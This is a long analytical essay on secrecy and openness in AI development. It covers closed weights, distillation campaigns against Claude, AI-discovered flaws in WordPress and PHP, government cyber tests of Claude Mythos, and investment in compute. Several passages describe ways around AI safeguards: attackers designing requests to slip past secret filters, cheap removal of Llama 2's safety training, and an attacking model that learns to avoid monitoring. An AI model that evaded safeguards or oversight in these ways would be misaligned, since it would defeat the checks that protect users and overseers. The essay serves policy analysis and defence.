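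By 2024 some safety advocates wanted researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether and share them only with trusted colleagues, even if this made alignment research harder. They argued that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so almost any published insight helps capabilities more than safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is one example in their favour. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it, and OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. But companies also use the method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Publishing an idea makes people safer if it brings forward adequate safety methods by more than it brings forward dangerous AI. Advocates of secrecy assume that this almost never happens, but nobody has measured how often it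 does.

Commercial secrecy is far more common. Most leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models, and since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has said little about how it trains its flagship models. When it released o1 in September 2024, OpenAI also began hiding the model's *chain of thought*, the long text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

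The table sorts these practices by what would happen if outsiders learned how each one worked.

| Practice | What stays hidden | If outsiders learn how the practice works |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | A file of numbers | The weights stay protected |
| Staged release | Larger versions, for some months | The delay still holds, unless someone trains a copy |
| Unpublished research | Ideas | Knowing the idea is enough to use it |
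| Hidden chain of thought | Text the model produces | Users may find ways to make the model reveal it |
| Secret safety filters | How the filters detect misuse | Attackers can design requests to get past them |

Closed weights come closest to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, and unpublished research is furthest from it. Secret filters are harder to place. Hall and colleagues note that a measure becomes easier to game once people know it, so publishing the details can make an AI system less useful. They see no good parallel in ordinary computer security.

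### How the secrets get out

Other people can independently discover what a developer keeps secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but three researchers in the United States reinvented it in 1977. The secret behind OpenAI's o1 lasted about four months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that also reasoned at length, and described how it was trained. DeepSeek may have learned from American models as well, but OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that would have been most useful to copy.

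Researchers also spread methods by publishing them and by changing jobs. In 2017 eight people at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. All eight had left Google by 2023, most to found or join start-ups. Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that employees and interns who move between organisations take ideas with them. Even if a company forbids them to take documents, they can still remember which methods worked.

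Unpublished work can still be stolen or leaked. In early 2023 a hacker read messages on an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. That February Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. This was a failure of access control, since Meta had sent out many copies and relied on every recipient to protect theirs.

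A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can protect them much better than its training methods, which an employee can give away in a short phone call. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out no more than one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days, and someone might notice in that time.

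*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and paying outsiders to attempt a theft. But Nevo and colleagues judged that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states would take years to develop and require help from governments. Today's access controls may therefore stop criminals and careless employees but fail against a determined intelligence agency.

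### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without access to the weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from authorised distillation, which companies use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), MiniMax made over 13 million of these requests, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek made over 150,000, including some that asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions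 about dissidents and party leaders.

These companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Each account made about 700 requests on average, which a busy programmer could match.

The campaigns continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the American radio station WDEZ, Anthropic named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among seven Chinese laboratories, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Anthropic may have become better at finding such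 traffic, but the figure makes it hard to believe that its February measures had deterred the copiers.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar accusations that month. It named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. It also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error is a reason for caution about the details, but it does not disprove the campaigns.

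China rejects the accusations and, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI. Copying also goes the other way. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to produce early training data for its own. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models because of it.

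### Defences against copying

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists Anthropic's defences, which include software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, tools that detect attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and stricter identity checks for some kinds of account. The security agencies also recommend that companies share information, because copiers spread their requests across several providers. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which even information sharing misses.

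The agencies also recommend altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful for training. Detection errors would mean that honest customers get altered answers too. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of honest requests. Of every 100,000 requests, it would flag 99 from copiers and 999 from honest customers, so about ten out of eleven altered answers would go to honest customers. A company can reduce the problem by judging whole accounts over weeks, but by then the copier has many of the answers. The agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers to detect such tricks.

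Hiding the chain of thought looks more promising, because someone copying the model can learn from the reasoning how to solve a problem, while the answer gives only the result. Experiments with defences that change or restrict a model's output suggest that withholding the reasoning works best, though only on tasks that need reasoning. But it also stops outside researchers from checking the reasoning for signs that the model is pursuing a goal of its own.

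Anthropic's figures count the attempts it found, so they do not show how much its defences reduce copying. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely. He also said there was no immediate "silver bullet". To know whether a defence works, a company would have to train one model on protected answers and another on unprotected ones, and compare them.

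### What a few months are worth

Even if every secret eventually gets out, the length of the delay matters. In 2026, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. During that lag, people can use a new ability only through a company that can refuse them. Afterwards, anyone with enough hardware can run a similar model and remove its safeguards.

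If a company also gives defenders a model h months before its release, and open-weight models match it L months after release, the defenders have h + L months to prepare. With three months of early access and a four-month lag, they have seven months.

Some preparations fit into that time. Companies can fix software they know to be faulty, banks can change how they verify callers, and governments can test whether a model helps people make weapons. Others take longer. Drug companies needed about 11 months after publication of the coronavirus genome to get a vaccine authorised, and that was exceptionally fast. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A lag of four to seven months therefore helps defenders who already have staff and a plan, but is too short for a government to create a regulator after seeing the danger.

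The lag is also an average. It may be longer for abilities that need a lot of computing power, and shorter for those that other models can easily learn from a leading model's answers. It would shrink if even one leading company published its model's weights, because everyone would then have access to the model.

### The case for openness

Hall and colleagues argue that openness makes systems safer because more people look for flaws. Software companies once threatened researchers who reported weaknesses, but many now pay them. Researchers usually tell the company first and the public later, once the company has had time to fix the flaw. AI researchers have less protection. Many AI products have terms of service that forbid or discourage the tests that would reveal flaws, and some researchers have had to remove findings from their papers.

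The physicist Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that open societies give information about military technology to their enemies but gain more than they lose in a long peacetime rivalry. The title comes from Niels Bohr, who called secrecy the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz thought technology advances when outsiders propose unexpected ideas and critics find mistakes, and that mistakes are hardest to correct when powerful people have reasons to defend them. He argued that secrecy keeps critics from attacking these mistakes in journals and meetings, so the person with more political influence usually wins.

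He also thought that secrecy corrupts an organisation gradually, as its members learn to use it to hide waste and advance their careers. That would explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded despite its secrecy. Its organisers built it quickly with people from open universities, and the war ended before these habits could spread.

Kantrowitz offers few examples, and some others count against him. IBM and the US National Security Agency knew in the 1970s about *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, but academics published it only around 1990. The leading AI companies have made rapid progress since they stopped describing their methods in detail. He could answer that these companies are young and have hired researchers from an open field, as the Manhattan Project did, but then the decline he predicts may come too late to matter.

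Kantrowitz wrote that "openness accelerates progress", so a safety advocate who believes him and wants slower AI progress has a reason to favour secrecy. But secrecy also slows the correction of mistakes, including mistakes about whether a system is safe.

Neither work is an argument for publishing weights. Hall and colleagues recommend stating clearly what a system does not protect against and giving outsiders a safe way to report flaws. Kantrowitz wanted public research on missile defence but thought the designs of decoy warheads should be "carefully guarded". Anthropic's September report calls "security through obscurity" no longer viable, but that passage concerns internet-connected computers, not weights.

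### Why weights are different

When someone finds a security hole in a web browser, its makers publish a patch, and users install it to protect themselves. A criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install an update that would make it refuse his requests, and the developer cannot recall the old copy or force him to replace it. Safeguards in a model's weights are also easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model on a budget of less than $200.

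A company that keeps its model's weights private can respond to a newly discovered danger within days by changing a filter, banning an account or withdrawing the model. It can also publish the weights later. Publishing them permanently removes the other options, which is a reason to wait when the company is unsure how dangerous the model is. However, open weights let independent researchers study a model's internals and prevent a few companies from deciding who may use it. These are strong reasons to publish a model that is known to be fairly harmless.

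Closed weights resemble a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Everyone may know that a company uses a transformer and roughly how the company trained it, but nobody can run the model without the weights. The comparison fails in two ways. A bank can replace a stolen key and make the old one useless, but a stolen model keeps working after its developer trains a new one. Nobody will guess a standard 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but a rival needs only its own training run to produce an equally capable model.

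Keeping weights closed offers less protection as training becomes cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years, even if chips did not get cheaper. Distillation could reduce the cost further. Guarding weights can delay most people's access to a dangerous level of ability, but not for decades.

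### Training advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project, opposes a different kind of secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he warned that a company might build AGI and use it internally without telling the public. A small group under competitive pressure would then judge whether the system was under control, while most of the world's experts did not know it existed. That group could also gain enormous power before voters or legislators could object.

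This is Kantrowitz's argument about cherished mistakes, applied to a mistake that may be impossible to undo. The problem becomes worse the better the company keeps its secret, so the argument does not depend on leaks.

A company can avoid the danger without publishing its weights or training methods. It could disclose its best internal model's capabilities, the tests it has run and its evidence that the model is safe, and it could protect employees who report problems. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2017. He thought openness about safety measures and goals would probably be good, but openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could intensify a race.

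Kokotajlo and Bostrom differ on disclosing capabilities. In a race model that Bostrom built with Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn how close their rivals are take fewer precautions. But a government that knows nothing about a company's best system cannot regulate it. Confidential reports to inspectors would avoid some of this conflict. Computer security has a similar practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone. Such reports would do less to prevent the concentration of power, since the officials who received them might be among those who stood to gain from it.

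### Whether leaks are a reason to accelerate

Whether to publish a model is a separate decision from how quickly to build the next one. A company can share its methods freely and train new models slowly, or keep everything secret and train them as quickly as possible. An accelerationist may combine the two decisions, arguing that if every frontier advance reaches the whole world within six months, holding anything back is pointless and developers should build and publish as fast as they can.

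If secrets leak, a company that builds a dangerous model should expect others to have a similar one soon, which makes building it more dangerous. Someone who has given up on secrecy therefore has more reason to want limits on training, because nobody can steal or distil a model that does not exist. Leaks also shorten the winner's lead in a race, which reduces the reward for winning unless AI improves so fast that a six-month lead is decisive.

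Accelerationists have a better argument about enforcement, which is that a pause has to bind every company and country able to train advanced models, and their number grows as methods spread. This weakens plans that depend on an agreement between a few laboratories more than it weakens plans to limit compute, because anyone using a leaked method still needs chips, and a warehouse full of chips is much harder to hide than the method.

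They can also argue that if attackers will get powerful AI anyway, defenders should have it first. That argument supports giving hospitals, banks and software maintainers early access to each model, and building protective technology sooner, as Buterin proposes. It does not require the next frontier model to arrive sooner. If the lag stays at four months when progress speeds up, defenders will have to prepare for more new abilities in the same time.

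## Hidden software flaws once AI can find them

The argument that defenders should have powerful AI before attackers do is strongest for software. Most large programs contain *vulnerabilities*, mistakes that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a computer. Many did no harm for decades because few experts could find them, and the work took weeks. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, but software security has also depended on flaws staying unknown, even to the developers. That protection disappears if an AI model can find such a flaw for a few dollars.

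Some accelerationists conclude that defenders need the strongest possible models soon, and that AI development should therefore speed up. There is good evidence that strong models help defenders, but much less evidence that defenders would benefit from getting new models faster.

### The cost of searching

In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search for flaws in WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. The model found a way for a stranger to take over a site. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $25 and the time at roughly ten hours. Brokers who buy undisclosed flaws pay $500,000 for one like it, according to the company's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). Comparing the two figures exaggerates the saving, because the $25 leaves out the researchers' skill and any searches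 that found nothing, but criminals could still afford many failed searches at that price.

Companies that keep their source code private also lose some protection. They ship programs as machine code, which computers can run but people find very hard to read. Experts can work out what the code does, and AI speeds this up. AI also speeds up the study of updates, which contain clues to the flaws they repair. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, described the effect to AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). It used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate an attack on a newly published flaw, and as long again for criminals to add it to their toolkits. He said both now happen within hours or days. But attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, and he saw no sign of that share rising.

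Searchlight Cyber withheld the details of the WordPress flaw over a weekend so that site owners could update, but two other security companies worked out the whole attack themselves in that time. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that attackers soon used the flaw on real sites.

### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In some of the tests, the model had to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level versions of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

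Each exercise tests an isolated skill, so the institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the test showed little about its skill with the equipment.

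In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the newer one would still succeed at least three more times than the older one in about one comparison in eight. Its success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence of progress. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities doubled every eight months, and it shortened that to 4.7 months in February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend,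 but that this may have been a single jump.

Neither simulated network had staff watching for intruders or the defensive software that companies often use. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it the network access that a real attacker must first obtain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Monitoring could make a large difference. If each of 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only 19 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. At 10 per cent per step, only 3 per cent would. A model that learned to avoid notice would do better, and the institute plans tests with active monitoring.

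### Anthropic's restricted release

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work instead of offering it to the public. The organisations included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Particle News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview with partner only access under Project Glasswing* adds that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups.

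The programmer Simon Willison endorsed the restriction the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic counted the flaws itself, and outsiders can check most of them only after they are fixed. But the British tests and other companies' discoveries that summer make the general claim believable.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

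PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a web server, according to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language (*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

A developer, not an AI, first noticed signs of the problem in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years. According to the Foundation's account, summarised in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the security team's work repeatedly stalled because the team feared publishing a wrong fix and had many other duties. Nobody knew how to turn the problem into an attack. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz, who told *WIRED* that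 an attacker could not have used it, "at least, not a human one".

On 30 July 2026 another security company, Calif, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools. By 11 August its researcher Ryan Austin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find an exploitable flaw. OpenAI's researchers reported the same underlying fault that day. Wiz reported it on 24 August, having found it by accident. Tzadik had asked an AI agent whether a WordPress weakness also affected Drupal, another program for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that Drupal was not affected but that PHP itself had a problem. He first thought this was a mistake, according to UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*.

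People still played a large part. The security consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person decided where Calif's model should look. The Foundation says people work on every fix and make every decision about it. About 15 people spent weeks on this one. They changed nearly 200 files and wrote more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*. Calif found the flaw in 12 days, and the fix came out 71 days later.

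The group kept the details secret for most of those ten weeks. On 20 October, however, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The maintainers moved the release forward by a day. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the fix early to prepare, published corrected software more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most site owners were still waiting for it, as Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports.

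The internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and later millions. Amazon had recorded one attempt four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The Foundation's director said she knew of no exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be right if the early attempt failed, but the attempt suggests that somebody outside the group already knew something.

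Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some of its experts thought the alarm had been excessive, but Card cautioned that nobody can see the whole internet.

One possible reason for the small number is that attackers need skill to adapt the method to each target. The security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a new target on an isolated system. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. Three open-weight models failed, one of them after more than 20 hours. A test with a single target is weak evidence, and Hacktron points out that stolen data is hard to sell and that criminals fear prison, which could also explain the small number. But if the result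 is typical, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones gave site owners useful time.

### When defenders gain more than attackers

AI helps defenders most when they search first and can fix what they find. Even then, a partial search can leave a program exposed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. If the defenders fix 90 of them at random, the attacker still has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

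The defenders' odds improve if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the defenders then fix the ones the attacker was most likely to find. The three reports on PHP, all within two weeks, suggest that this happens. But all three teams used GPT-5.6 Sol, at least in part, and an attacker with a different model might find different flaws. The overlap also means that if a company finds a flaw and delays fixing it, someone else will probably find it soon.

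Money also matters, since the British tests showed that models got further with larger budgets. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. Volunteers may be unable to afford this alone, but defenders can share the cost. A single repair to PHP protects everyone who installs it, while attackers may have to pay again for each target. Cloudflare says it protected its customers, including those who pay nothing, about nine hours before the public announcement, and that they didn't have to do anything.

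Defenders can also search a program for flaws before they release it. Some use *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that Anthropic applied it in October to more than 100 open-source software libraries and found errors that ordinary testing had missed for years. If the proof is sound, an attacker cannot find a violation of that requirement, but may exploit something the requirement left out.

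Old and neglected software benefits least. Nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that their developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). The maintainers issued no official fix for PHP 8.1 or older versions. Volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý prepared updates for some of these versions, but owners still had to learn about and install them. The announcement put those who did not at greater risk, because attackers learned from it where to look. The same is true of home routers, hospital scanners and factory controllers whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

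Even companies with current software often delay updates to test them, because a hurried update can break a working system. Suppose an update has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 million failure, and a break-in would cost $50 million. Testing that prevented the failure would save $50,000 on average, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during the delay were below 0.1 per cent. Companies had time to test when attackers needed months to exploit a flaw, but they don't when attackers need only hours.

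### Who should get the models first

According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen defenders, while customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol fairly freely for security work. Broad release includes people a selection committee would have overlooked, but it gives attackers the same tool on the same day. Vetted access gives defenders a head start, which is most useful when they can install a fix before attackers catch up.

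Many open-source developers object that vetted access lets AI companies decide who counts as a defender. Large companies have the contracts and staff to qualify, but much of the software they depend on comes from volunteers who may have neither. A maintainer without access has to wait for reports from those who have it. With an open-weight model, maintainers can look for flaws themselves, without showing an unrepaired one to an AI company. The objection describes a real problem, since the PHP Foundation, for example, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. But it is a stronger argument for giving maintainers early access than for releasing the model to everyone immediately, because understaffed projects are also least able to respond when attackers get the model.

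OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme partly meets the objection. More than 30 open-source projects had committed to it when OpenAI published *Daybreak securing the world*. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help to write and test the repair. The checks also address a separate complaint, that people with AI tools overwhelm maintainers with poor reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool cURL and has been one of the sharpest critics of those reports, joined the programme, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*.

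### Whether defence requires faster AI development

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged organisations to improve their security at "unprecedented speed" in *The Defender's Window*, which he wrote after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The window is the period in which defenders can use frontier models to fix their systems before attackers have similar models. This is a good reason to use existing models quickly, but it would be a reason to build the next one sooner only if the lack of a stronger model were holding defenders back.

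A developer had seen signs of the PHP problem two years earlier, and the PHP Foundation blamed the delay on its own decision-making and lack of resources. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) reports that Austin said he had used no models or tools that others could not get. OpenAI says that finding flaws used to be the bottleneck, but that defenders are now overwhelmed by the number found. If maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month, a model that finds 300 real flaws a month adds 200 to the backlog, and one that finds 600 adds 500. More maintainers would shrink the backlog, and so would AI that writes reliable repairs, but people still have to check and install the repairs.

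Stronger models sometimes find flaws that weaker ones miss, so defenders should want them. But a developer can give each new model to defenders first whether it builds one every six months or every two years. Anthropic said in its Glasswing statement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, that defending the world's computer systems "might take years" while frontier AI would advance substantially within months. If so, defenders would benefit from a longer gap between models as well as early access to each one.

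The accelerationist argument is stronger when attackers build their own models. If American companies slowed down and a hostile government did not, defenders would lose some or all of their head start. A limit that covered every leading developer would avoid this problem, and so would delaying public release while defenders kept their access.

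## How investment in models and chips becomes larger training runs

Money strongly affects how soon the next frontier model reaches defenders or attackers. Developers train these models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and in 2026 investors, lenders and customers supplied hundreds of billions of dollars to buy more. This spending is strong evidence that developers will have more compute next year than this year. Many accelerationists also take it as proof that AI progress will continue at its current pace, but executives decide how much of the compute goes into training a new model, and they sometimes find better uses for it.

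### The size of a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

C = N × P × u × T

N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer uses 200,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. If they achieve 40 per cent of their peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run takes

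200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, it costs about $960 million.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the compute, but some are harder to raise than others. Buying more chips mainly takes money. Getting faster chips depends on Nvidia and a few rivals. A developer could train for a year instead of 100 days, but competitors might release something better before it finished. The share of peak speed that chips reach tends to fall as runs grow, because chips wait for data from one another and more of them fail. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate of interruptions per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would be interrupted about every 15 minutes.

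OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said that no single cluster of chips had enough compute for the training run. His team had to spread it over several clusters and synchronize them.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and that Musk's company xAI used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, both released in 2025. The largest known run therefore grew about 25-fold between March 2023 and July 2025, or about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a longer-run rate of fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute. Developers have not disclosed the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and there seem to be no comparable outside estimates, so it is unclear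 whether that growth has continued.

### The investment loop

A company with a capable model can sell access to it. Investors buy shares and banks lend because of the revenue and the prospect of more. The company spends the money on chips, many of which it needs to serve customers. It can also use the chips to train a better model, which brings in more customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

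Anthropic went through this cycle very quickly in 2026. It earned $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. On 19 November it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares SpaceX's underwriters then bought. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

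The loop can also work against a company whose model disappoints. *The Wall Street Journal* compared how much businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after it released GPT-6 in September. It then fell to the mid-thirties, and the *Journal*'s sources blamed weak sales on a cool reception for the next model, GPT-6.2. These figures come secondhand from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a scornful account of OpenAI's finances. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so their spending probably swings more than the whole market's. Still, a company that lets its best model fall behind can lose business within weeks, which is a strong reason to keep training.

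Some of the money invested in AI developers returns to the investors as payment for computing. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on computing from each of them. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales before any outside customer has paid for AI. This gets data centres built sooner when demand is real, but it can also make demand look stronger than it is.

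### What companies spend and earn

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own most of the data centres that AI developers rent. Their capital spending (spending on long-lived assets) came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the whole of 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent about $250 billion in 2024. Only part of this money pays for training, because the totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and even the AI chips will be used much of the time to answer customers' requests.

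Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are now spending more than their businesses bring in. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to the *Financial Times* as relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-centre owners could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them $163 billion short of cash.

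Figures for the two leading developers differ in quality. Anthropic filed its results with the US securities regulator. OpenAI is still private, and most of what the public knows about its finances comes from reporters' unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one such source, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) takes its figures for operating losses from that article.

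| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Unaudited company filing |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | Unaudited company filing |
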